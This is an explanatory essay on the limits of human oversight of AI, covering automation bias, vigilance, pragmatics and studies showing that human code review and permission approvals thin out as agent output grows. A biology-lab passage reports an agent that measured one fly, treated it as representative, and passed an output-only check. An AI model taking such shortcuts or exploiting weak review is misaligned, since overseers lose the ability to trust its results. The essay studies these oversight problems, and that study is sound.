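In the tests described so far, people had to look for themselves, but an overseer of AI often has the machine's answer in front of her. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that answer instead of checking for oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that this bias produces errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, when she does nothing because the machine did not prompt her.

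Complacency is a related failure, in which people check a machine too seldom because it usually works. In a 1993 flight simulation, volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. Someone who divides her attention sensibly will look only occasionally at a machine that rarely fails, so she will sometimes miss a failure. To prove complacency, an experimenter would have to show that she looked less often than she should have.

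In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and traced both to how people allocate attention. They found complacency mainly where other tasks competed with monitoring. Both affected experts as well as novices, and working in a team did not prevent automation bias.

The clearest measurements of people working with AI come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

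| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters made up the suggestions, and a real product would presumably be wrong less often than twelve times in forty. People would then have fewer chances to be misled, but Wolfe's results suggest that they might be even less likely to notice each error.

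Other studies report smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants gave a diagnosis before and after they saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Committing to an answer first may have protected them from the AI's errors, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Accepting the advice would improve accuracy on average unless the AI was wrong much more often than it was right, which helps to explain why people accept it.

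### What practice changes

Training makes each chunk larger but hardly affects the number of chunks a person can hold. Learning to do this takes time. When Smith gave volunteers five to ten minutes to study one of his codes, they improved less than he had expected, apparently because they lost the next group of digits while still translating the last. The benefit is also limited to familiar material, as the random chessboards showed. *Contributions from Long-Term Memory Explain Superior Visual Working Memory Performance* supports the same conclusion for pictures. People seem to remember meaningful objects better than simple shapes, but the advantage disappeared when the experimenters used the same objects repeatedly, so it probably comes from long-term memory.

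Practicing the same two tasks over many sessions can shrink the refractory delay to a small fraction of its original length, but this is little use to a reviewer, whose decisions differ from case to case.

Breaks and feedback improve vigilance more than experience does. Mackworth's watchers maintained their early performance if they alternated half an hour on with half an hour off, or if he told them after each double step whether they had caught it. Wolfe's group reduced misses of rare targets by adding short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback. The searchers then raised more false alarms, so they had mostly become more willing to report targets rather than better at spotting them. A company can give a reviewer this kind of feedback only on faults it already knows about.

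Warnings do little against automation bias while the advice is on the screen. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a 2026 experiment, people sorted samples of dark and light cells, some with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. People without the AI misclassified 4% of these samples. Those with the AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if warned that it could err. Individual error rates varied widely. The warning seemed to help more in a second phase, when the error rates on the same type of sample were 24% without a warning and 15% with one, compared with 6% for people who had worked unaided from the start.

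### Bainbridge's argument

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew several of these limits together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about factories and aircraft. She argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people whatever they could not automate. Operators must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

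An operator who watches a machine that seldom fails is doing the task on which the performance of Mackworth's volunteers declined within half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. To take over from the machine, the operator needs skills that she no longer practises. Hallsworth gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot cut out and the pilots, who had to fly by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. The operator also needs to know what the machine has been doing, but because she has not been running the process, she has to build that picture in working memory while the fault develops. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to people who approve the actions of AI agents and come to do so without paying close attention.

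Bainbridge's remedies included regular practice at the controls and training on simulators. She noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She saw no such remedy where a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more facts than a person can, or weigh them faster. The operator cannot check those decisions in detail as they happen, and can only judge more generally whether the results are acceptable.

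## How listeners work out what a speaker takes for granted

People put only part of what they mean into words. Listeners work out the rest from what they know, what they can see, and what they think the speaker takes for granted. Linguists call the study of this process pragmatics. The process helps explain how people can understand each other quickly even though they exchange words slowly, and why they sometimes misunderstand each other without noticing.

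### Slow speech and quick inference

In *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics*, the linguist Stephen Levinson (2024) argues that listeners infer what speakers take for granted because people can understand speech faster than they can produce it. Nobody can say more than seven or eight syllables a second. A speaker has to decide what to say, find the words, put them in order and coordinate more than a hundred muscles. Levinson calculates a ceiling of 96 bits per second for English, though in practice people speak at about 39. He argues that listeners could take in much more. They easily understand a recording of fast speech played at three times its original speed, and he thinks they would probably still follow it at four times the maximum speaking rate.

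The last figure is hard to believe. Four times 7.5 syllables a second is 1,800 syllables a minute, or about 1,200 English words at one and a half syllables each. That exceeds even the 1,000 words a minute that Brysbaert accepts as the limit for reading. But a modest gap is enough for the argument, and one exists, since adults read about one and a half times as fast as narrators speak.

A speaker who cannot talk faster can still lead his listener to draw more conclusions from what he says. Levinson describes five ways to do so. People add gestures and facial expressions. They use one sentence to do two things, as when a caller asks whether a friend is going to a party and the friend correctly understands that the caller also wants a lift. They use figures of speech, choose between near-identical wordings, and rely on the context. The last two depend most on premises, which are things the speaker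 takes for granted that imply what he says or make sense of it.

### Grice on implied meaning

In lectures in 1967, the British philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how listeners get from words to meaning. Davies (2000) illustrates it with an exchange in which one person asks whether there is another pint of milk and the other replies, "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The reply doesn't mention milk, but any competent speaker of English understands that there is none left and that there will soon be some.

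Grice's explanation starts from what he called the Cooperative Principle. People expect each other to contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided this expectation into four groups of maxims. A speaker should say what he believes and has evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. He should also give the right amount of information, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* breaks down into being as informative as required and no more informative than that. The person who asked about the milk can then reason as follows:

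- Taken literally, the reply does not answer the question.
- The speaker is presumably cooperating, so his reply must have something to do with milk.
- It would if the milk had run out and he meant to buy some, because supermarkets sell milk.
- He knows that she can work this out and has done nothing to stop her, so this is what he means.

Grice called a conclusion of this kind an implicature. It rests on a premise that neither person states, namely that supermarkets sell milk.

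Other implicatures come from what a speaker could have said but didn't. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, because a speaker who knew they all did would normally have said "all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradicting himself, so "not all" must be the listener's inference rather than part of what the words mean. Levinson adds a rule about wording. If someone "opened the door", she presumably turned the handle, but if she "caused the door to open", the listener assumes she did it in some unusual way.

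In *Understanding verbal understanding*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (1994) argues that even the explicit part of a message requires inference. "It's late" may refer to a train, a payment or the hour. If it refers to a train that was due at 5:25, a railway controller with a stopwatch may mean that it arrived at 5:26, while a weary passenger would mean it much more loosely. Listeners also have to work out the context, because deciding which facts are relevant is part of understanding the sentence.

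In the simplest strategy Sperber describes, a listener accepts the first interpretation that comes to mind and is relevant enough to be worth her attention. He calls this naive optimism because it works only if the speaker is both competent and benevolent. A competent speaker foresees which interpretation will come to mind first, and a benevolent one makes sure it is the one he intends. Both assumptions are reasonable among friends but less so with a salesman, and it is unsettled whether they hold for an AI system.

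Grice's steps show why a conclusion is reasonable, but they do not explain how a listener reaches it so quickly. For example, if someone asks whether John is in and is told that his coat is on the hook, she concludes that he is probably nearby. Levinson admits that nobody knows how a listener picks the intended conclusion from so many possible ones within a few hundred milliseconds.

### Presupposition and common ground

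Some wordings reveal a speaker's premises directly. "Sue regrets yelling at Tom" and "Sue doesn't regret yelling at Tom" both take it for granted that Sue yelled at Tom. Linguists call such a premise a presupposition, and it usually remains when the sentence is negated. A listener can therefore check for one by imagining the sentence negated. Whether a colleague says that the dean has stopped making sexist comments or that the dean hasn't stopped, the colleague assumes that the dean used to make them.

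The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treated presuppositions as something people have, rather than as a property of sentences. The common ground of a conversation is what everyone in it takes for granted and knows the others take for granted too. Stalnaker pictured it as the set of possible situations they have not yet ruled out. An assertion that the others accept removes the situations in which it is false.

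Strictly speaking, common ground seems to require an endless series of beliefs. For two people to share the fact that there is a book on the table, each must know that the other sees it, know that the other knows this, and so on. Levinson prefers the psychologist Herbert Clark's solution, in which people need only a shared basis for the belief, such as both sitting in front of the book.

Common ground changes as people talk. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), compared it to the score in a baseball game. But while the score in baseball doesn't change to make a batter right when he walks to first base too early, common ground often changes to make what a speaker says acceptable. Lewis called this accommodation. His rule, which Abbott quotes, is that if someone says something that requires a presupposition nobody has made yet, then within limits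 that presupposition comes into existence at that moment. For example, someone who says, "I'm sorry I'm late, the train broke down," lets everyone know that he came by train without saying so directly.

*Philosophy of Language*, a set of MIT lecture notes, asks whether the rule of accommodation only fills gaps or can also overturn what a listener already believes. A listener who had watched the speaker park his car would hardly accept that he came by train. Accommodation therefore seems to work most smoothly when the listener has no opinion on the subject, which is also when she is least likely to notice a false premise.

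A listener can hear every word and still be unsure what a speaker means without knowing what the speaker takes for granted. Sperber and his colleague Deirdre Wilson discuss a guest who is offered coffee and replies, "Coffee would keep me awake." He is refusing if he wants to go to bed and accepting if he has a long drive ahead, so the host needs to know his plans to understand the answer.

### Predicting what comes next

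Listeners also use what they know to predict the words themselves. In Shannon's 1951 guessing experiments, a person saw the beginning of a text and guessed the next letter until she got it right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the reader needed one guess for 79 of them and more than five for eight. Shannon estimated that a reader who knows the previous hundred letters has between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty about the next one, which is where the usual figure of about one bit per character comes from.

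He also imagined that the reader had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. The sender could then replace each letter with the number of guesses it took, turning the message into mostly ones. The twin could recover the original by making that many guesses for each letter. A stranger with different habits would get nonsense from the same numbers. A receiver can recover a message shortened this way only if they make the same predictions as the sender.

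Spoken words also disappear as soon as they arrive. Speech brings ten to fifteen sounds a second, and the memory of a raw sound fades in about a tenth of a second. The listener has to chunk sounds into words before later sounds overwrite them, then chunk the words into phrases and the phrases into the gist of what the speaker means. The cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater called this time pressure the "Now-or-Never bottleneck" in a 2016 paper. It gives the listener a strong reason to predict, because she needs less of the sound to recognise a word she expects.

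"Never" is probably too strong. Klinton Bicknell and colleagues replied that listeners keep some detail for longer. When an experimenter alters the first sound of a word so that it could be "dent" or "tent", a later word, such as "fender" or "forest", influences which one people report. Listeners can therefore delay a decision for at least a few words, but not indefinitely.

The timing of conversation suggests that people also predict whole replies. Levinson reports that the gap between one person's turn and the next is mostly 200 to 250 milliseconds. But a speaker needs at least 600 milliseconds to get from an idea to the first sound of a word, and about 1,500 to prepare a simple sentence. To answer with a sentence after a gap of 200 milliseconds, the listener has to start preparing it 1,300 milliseconds before the other person stops. An average turn lasts about two seconds, so she starts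 after hearing roughly the first third, and by then she needs to know whether the turn is a question, an offer or a complaint. Brain recordings suggest that people can sometimes recognise this within the first syllable or two.

Many psycholinguists doubt that people routinely plan a reply while they are still listening, since both tasks use the same mental processes. People may instead start with "well" or "um" to gain time. Levinson answers that even these words take time to choose, since by Hick's law picking one of half a dozen takes more than half a second. But the time Hick's law predicts depends on uncertainty, so someone who nearly always starts with "well" needs little time to choose. Many turns are also answers such as "yes" or "okay", which need hardly any planning. The short gaps between turns show that listeners must begin preparing a reply before a turn ends, but they are weaker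 evidence of how much of the reply is ready by then.

### The saving from finding the premise first

A small example shows how much a shared premise can shorten instructions. An electrician working in one of four rooms calls down to his assistant at the fuse box to switch the power in that room on or off. With four rooms and two settings, there are eight possible instructions. If all eight are equally likely each time, each instruction takes 3 bits.

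Now suppose that he stays in one room and the assistant knows it. The room picks out one of four pairs of instructions, which takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After that, "on" or "off" is enough, at 1 bit each. For ten instructions:

- If she treats each one separately, she needs 10 × 3 = 30 bits.
- If she finds out the room first, she needs 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 bits.

For n instructions, the saving is 3n − (2 + n) = 2(n − 1) bits. It is zero for one instruction and grows by 2 bits with each additional one, so a premise is worth looking for when a conversation will be long. The electrician may not have to state the premise, because the assistant may have seen him walk into the kitchen.

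An ideal listener could learn the premise at any point and reinterpret everything she had heard so far, so the sum does not prove that she has to find the premise first. If the speaker's first instruction is "kitchen, off" and she realises that he is staying in the kitchen, she needs 3 bits for that instruction and 1 for each of the other nine, which again makes 12.

Because of how human memory works, context helps listeners more when it comes before a passage than after it. In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson read people a vague passage about arranging things into groups, being careful not to do too many at once, and repeating the procedure later. People who were told beforehand that it was about washing clothes recalled an average of 5.8 of its 18 ideas. Those who were never told the topic recalled 2.8, and those who were told only afterward recalled 2.7. By then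 they had apparently forgotten too much of the wording to make sense of it, as one would expect if listeners have to recode speech as it arrives.

The same example shows what happens when the listener assumes the wrong premise. If the electrician is in the bedroom and his assistant believes he is in the kitchen, she will switch the wrong circuit all ten times. She can't detect the mistake from his words, because "on" and "off" make equally good sense for either room. Naming the room would have added two bits to each instruction, but that redundancy would have corrected her at the first "bedroom, off."

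If she is 90% sure of the room, she will get one instruction in ten wrong on average, the same as if she misheard one in ten at random. But the errors are bunched together, so there is a 10% chance that she gets all ten wrong, which would almost never happen with random mishearing. He can guard against this by giving one of the ten instructions in full, which only raises the total from 12 bits to 14 and shows her whether she has the right room.

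### The rational speech act model

Grice's account is informal and does not specify how confident a listener should be in what she infers. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), describe the rational speech act model, which does. In this model, a literal listener believes only what the words literally mean, and a speaker chooses words that would help that listener. A pragmatic listener hears the words and works out what such a speaker probably meant.

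Suppose there are two faces. One has glasses, and the other has glasses and a hat. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only "glasses" or "hat". The listener thinks both faces equally likely beforehand. The model uses three formulas, in which ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to one:

literal(face | word) ∝ prior(face), if the word is true of the face, and 0 otherwise

speaker(word | face) ∝ literal(face | word)^α

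pragmatic(face | word) ∝ speaker(word | face) × prior(face)

The number α measures how reliably the speaker picks the more helpful word. With α = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

| | Face with glasses only | Face with glasses and hat |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener hears "glasses" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener hears "hat" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that the speaker says "glasses" for this face | 1 | 1/3 |
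| Chance that the speaker says "hat" for this face | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener hears "glasses" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Only "glasses" is true of the plain face, so the speaker always uses that word for it. Both words are true of the other face, but "hat" is twice as helpful because it leaves the literal listener certain instead of undecided, so she says "hat" two times in three and "glasses" one time in three. When the pragmatic listener hears "glasses", he weighs 1 × 1/2 for the plain face against 1/3 × 1/2 for the other. The ratio is three to one, so he gives the plain face a probability of 3/4.

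"Glasses" is true of both faces, so its literal meaning doesn't help the listener choose between them, yet his uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.81. The inference is stronger if he thinks the speaker chooses words more carefully. With α = 4, he gives the plain face a probability of 17/18. The inference also depends on his prior beliefs. If both of them started out 90% sure that it was the face with the hat, with α = 1 he gives the plain face a probability of only 19% after hearing "glasses".

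The model has predicted people's judgments well in simple experiments. In one set, people saw a few geometric shapes and divided $100 in bets among the shapes a speaker might mean. The average bets closely matched the model's predictions once the researchers had measured people's prior expectations, but an average doesn't show that each person reasons this way. The model can also be extended to further rounds of "she thinks that I think". In most experiments, people performed at chance when the answer required more rounds, though in one about 15% of them seemed to manage it.

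A listener also has to know what else the speaker could have said. Most five-year-olds accept "some of the horses jumped over the fence" as a description when all three horses jumped. But three-year-olds show signs of drawing the right inference in games like the one with the faces, where the alternatives are in front of them. Goodman and Frank favour the explanation that the older children can make such inferences but don't think of "all" as an alternative to "some".

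Listeners also take into account that the speaker could have said nothing. Rohde, Hoek and colleagues (2022), in *This better be interesting*, asked people to guess how many T-shirts a man called Liam has, choosing between an ordinary number and a higher one. When they read that a neighbour "thinks" Liam has a certain number, they favoured the ordinary one. When she "announced" it, they split evenly. The same happened when she said it unprompted rather than in reply to a question. People evidently reasoned that she wouldn't volunteer an unremarkable fact, although the effect was moderate.

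Saying too much has a similar effect. In *The lady doth protest too much!* (2026), Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues showed 60 people text-message conversations in which someone mentioned a decision, either without giving reasons or with four. Readers took the reasons as a sign that the writer had expected disapproval when the decision was trivial, such as ordering a takeaway, but not when it was serious, such as moving to a new flat. The reasons made the trivial decisions look neither better nor worse.

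### Wrong premises

In January 1990, Avianca Flight 052 approached New York with little fuel left. Controllers put it into three holding patterns, and it eventually crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. As Levinson tells it, the co-pilot repeatedly said they needed priority and were running out of fuel, but nobody in the cockpit used the word "emergency". The controllers assumed that a crew in real danger would use the strongest word available, just as a listener assumes that "some" means "not all". Investigators also blamed the crew's fuel management, but the misunderstanding shows how listeners can keep an assumption despite evidence against it. The controllers kept theirs because they heard each new mention of fuel as coming from a crew that had not declared an emergency.

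People often do not realise that another premise is possible, because they have little reason to look for one once they have found a premise that fits every sentence. In 1977 the psychologist Richard Anderson and colleagues gave students two ambiguous passages. In one, a man called Rocky, who could be a wrestler or a prisoner, gets up from a mat and plans his escape. Physical education students tended to read it as a wrestling match, and music students as a prison break. The other passage was about a gathering of friends who might be playing either cards or music. About six in ten students said afterwards that a different interpretation had never occurred to them.

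Listeners also tend to rely on their own view of a scene when the speaker's is different, though they do take the speaker's view into account some of the time. Boaz Keysar and colleagues tested this in 2003 with a set of shelves that two people saw from opposite sides. The participant hid a roll of sticky tape in a paper bag, so he knew his partner did not know what was inside. She then asked him to move "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see. About seven in ten participants tried to move the bag at least once. Other researchers found that listeners favoured the visible object from very early on when it and the hidden one fitted the words equally well, but the hidden one still distracted them.

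Speakers overestimate how well listeners will understand them. In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, a Stanford graduate student, people tapped out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them. The listeners recognised 3 of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine the taps without it.

People agree less on the meanings of ordinary words than they think. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others shared their own. People have to build common ground, and feedback helps. The same review describes people who repeatedly had to identify abstract figures for a partner. They first described one figure at length, as someone on skates with both arms stretched forward, and later just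 called it "the ice skater". In related experiments, pairs who communicated by drawing came to use simple marks that outsiders could not understand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) applies the problem to explanations. Inferential distance is his term for the number of steps between what an audience already accepts and what a speaker wants it to accept. He argues that people explaining something usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. A biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because the physicist has learned to value simplicity in a theory. The same argument sounds weak to someone without that training, who then thinks the biologist is arrogant, while the biologist thinks the listener is stupid.

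Yudkowsky traces the error to prehistoric bands of at most 200 people, in which everyone had the same background knowledge. He offers no evidence for that history, but people make the error whether or not he is right about its origin. The tappers in Newton's study made much the same error about a tune rather than a theory. Yudkowsky recommends starting from something the audience already accepts and laying out every step from there.

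People have an easier remedy in conversation, because they can guess and correct themselves. Levinson cites a maxim from Harvey Sacks and Emanuel Schegloff, two founders of conversation analysis, that speakers should "oversuppose and undertell", adding detail only when the listener turns out to need it. For example, a speaker says "It was Ben?" and waits for a sign of recognition. If none comes, he tries "Ben Wallace?" and then "The man who lives in the apartment above me?"

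This works less well as the audience grows. In *You Get About Five Words* (2019), Raymond Arnold, who writes for the forum LessWrong, estimates how much detail a person can convey to groups of different sizes. Talking with one colleague for three hours every working day comes to about 4.3 million words a year, and the colleague can ask questions throughout. Ten people might read a few books, or 200,000 words. A thousand might read one blog post, and a speaker addressing more people than that can convey about five words.

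Arnold warns that his numbers are made up or poorly sourced, so nobody should treat the figure of five words as a measurement. The general decline is plausible, because a speaker cannot check what thousands of people take for granted, and they cannot ask him questions. Five words can still convey a lot to people who already share the premises behind them. The American patriot Paul Revere's lantern signal for a British advance, "One if by land, two if by sea", was enough for people who knew the arrangement, but anyone else in Boston would have seen only a light in a church tower.

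## The view that human review cannot keep pace

Some critics conclude from these limits that human review of AI is already becoming nominal, with people approving work they have not examined. They argue that ordinary facts about law, attention and competition are enough to cause this, even if AI systems are neither hostile nor cleverer than people.

### The argument

*The Supervision Paradox*, a 2026 preprint, starts from three simultaneous constraints: people remain legally liable for work an AI system did, a person can process only so much in a day, and economic pressure drives companies to raise the output of their AI systems past that limit.

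Suppose the programmer needs twenty minutes to read each of her agent's 600-line changes. Reviewing twenty changes a day takes her six hours and forty minutes. If her company runs three such agents to keep up with a competitor, reviewing all their changes would take her twenty hours a day. The company doesn't want to leave two-thirds of the work unused, and she can't pass her responsibility to the agents, so she signs off on changes she has not read.

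In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the driver, and an overseer may similarly take the blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented, which protects the technology and the company that built it.

*The Supervision Paradox* argues that the company won't slow down when faults get through, because only the errors that someone detects give it a reason to. People who read AI output all day also come to treat it as the norm, so they detect fewer errors even when they are paying attention. The undetected errors accumulate until they cause a sudden, large loss.

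According to the preprint, better models cannot prevent this. A simple formula shows what that claim requires:

expected loss = changes × share faulty × share of faults missed × cost per fault

If an agent makes 1,000 changes a month, 2% of them faulty, and a reviewer misses half of the faults, ten get through. If output triples and the reviewer now misses 80% of faults, the number rises to 48. But if a better model makes only 0.4% of the changes faulty, the number falls back to about ten. More capable models can therefore offset higher output as long as their error rate falls fast enough. The preprint counters that the error rate can never reach zero, so enough output will eventually outweigh any improvement. That may be true in the long run, but a company can't use it to predict whether its losses will rise next year.

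People who hold this view disagree about the remedy. *The Supervision Paradox* proposes limiting AI output to what people can process, and predicts that the autonomous use of AI in high-stakes fields will shrink as AI improves. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, wants to speed up checking by having AI review what AI writes. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". Mitchell and colleagues would keep the human reviewer and have developers and employers design the work around the reviewer's attention and skills. The policy scholar Ben Green, writing in 2022 about government algorithms, argued that people cannot do what oversight laws require of them. He wanted agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it, rather than rely on an official to catch its mistakes.

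### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence about reviewers' workload comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to use AI to double the number of changes each merged into the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3.

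The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. For a reviewer, the size of the increase matters more than its cause. Across the company, the number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

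The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, those percentages give roughly the following for every 100 changes in early 2025:

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
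| Did not review the change | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number that went through without a human comment quadrupled, from 61 to 245. Automatic AI reviewers made up for much of the missing human comment, and the share of changes they looked at rose from about 19% to 84%. Some of the approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading, since a good change needs no comment. This seems less likely for most of them, because the typical reviewer's approvals without comment doubled while her reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

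The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if this thinner review had let many more bad changes through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of changes that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Reviewers took about 20% longer over AI-written changes than over others of the same size, which suggests that they did not just approve them without checking.

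These results are evidence against the prediction that quality would collapse within a year. He and his colleagues caution that their measures don't capture undiscovered defects, service failures, or code that will be hard to maintain. The argument in *The Supervision Paradox* also allows for a long period without visible problems before a sudden loss. This makes it hard to test, because a flat rate of reversals fits both its prediction and the view that nothing is wrong.

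### Review in other projects

Human review of public code has also thinned. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a regular contributor submitted rose by a median of 183%. Where there was no sign of AI use, people still reviewed about 80% of the changes. But they wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines as before, and only 36% as many where AI use was evident.

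Part of that fall comes from longer changes, since a reviewer who writes two comments on every change will write fewer per line as the changes get longer. Even so, each line now gets less human discussion. People were least likely to review changes from 42 accounts that submit in bulk with automatic tools. The human review rate for those accounts was about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

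The companies that build AI are in the same position. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that work can meet this definition even if the person does not understand what she approves. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

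Groups of agents also write to one another, which gives reviewers more to read. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July. If those also averaged 80 words each, one person would need about ten working weeks to read them.

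### Approving one command at a time

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users have stopped looking, but it limits how much information their verdicts can carry. A choice that goes one way 97% of the time has an entropy of 0.19 bits. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, so each verdict on a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits.

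Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research firm hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more requests, a steeper decline than Mackworth found among his watchers. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

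Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with that classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and someone protecting her own files might do better. Still, many users evidently don't want to review permission requests, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

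### Right answers from wrong methods

Counting lines and messages understates the work if a reviewer has to check how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers were testing how well agents do routine analysis. In one task, the agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare their speed with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate each fly's average speeds and then average those across the group.

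The agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of its output alone. When the team looked at its steps, they found that it had measured one fly and treated it as representative of the others. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The fly happened to be close to the group's average, and a less typical one would have given a wrong answer.

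Another task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. A fly alternates its left and right legs as it walks, so one line on a graph should rise as the other falls, and Ryo could check this at a glance. But he described an error that this check would miss. Some programming languages number the first video frame zero and others number it one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for the difference, every label shifts by one frame and the graph still looks plausible.

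These cases come from a single laboratory, so they cannot show how often agents take such shortcuts. Its researchers were also studying agents and had time to investigate, unlike a reviewer with forty more changes waiting. Passi and Singh conclude that users cannot handle oversight alone. They want builders to make it easier to trace a result back to the steps that produced it, and employers to give overseers the time, training and authority to act on what they find.

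### Losing the skill to review

More reviewers could check more work, but they might not stay good at it. Mitchell and colleagues, following Bainbridge, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer learns to recognise bad code partly by writing code and fixing it when it breaks. If an agent does both, she gets less practice at the skills she needs to judge its work, and a newcomer may never acquire them.

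The better evidence concerns newcomers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose work Bodkin and colleagues summarise, ran randomised experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. In a 2025 study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who relied on a language model remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it. Recordings of their brain activity also showed weaker connections between regions, though this may mean only that they were trying less hard at the time.

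Neither study shows that experts lose skills they already have, or that people who have reviewed AI work for years catch fewer faults. The argument is plausible for experts too, since pilots who seldom fly by hand can lose some of that skill, but the studies do not show how fast a reviewer's skill would decline or how much practice would preserve it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that weak review could make the AI itself harder to review. Developers often train models on people's ratings and approvals, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it.

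### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for sensitive purposes such as the administration of justice or access to education. Under Article 14, providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

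- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so none of this binds anyone yet. They say most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that edits a company's website would probably fall outside Article 14. They consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems that companies build to run largely without people.

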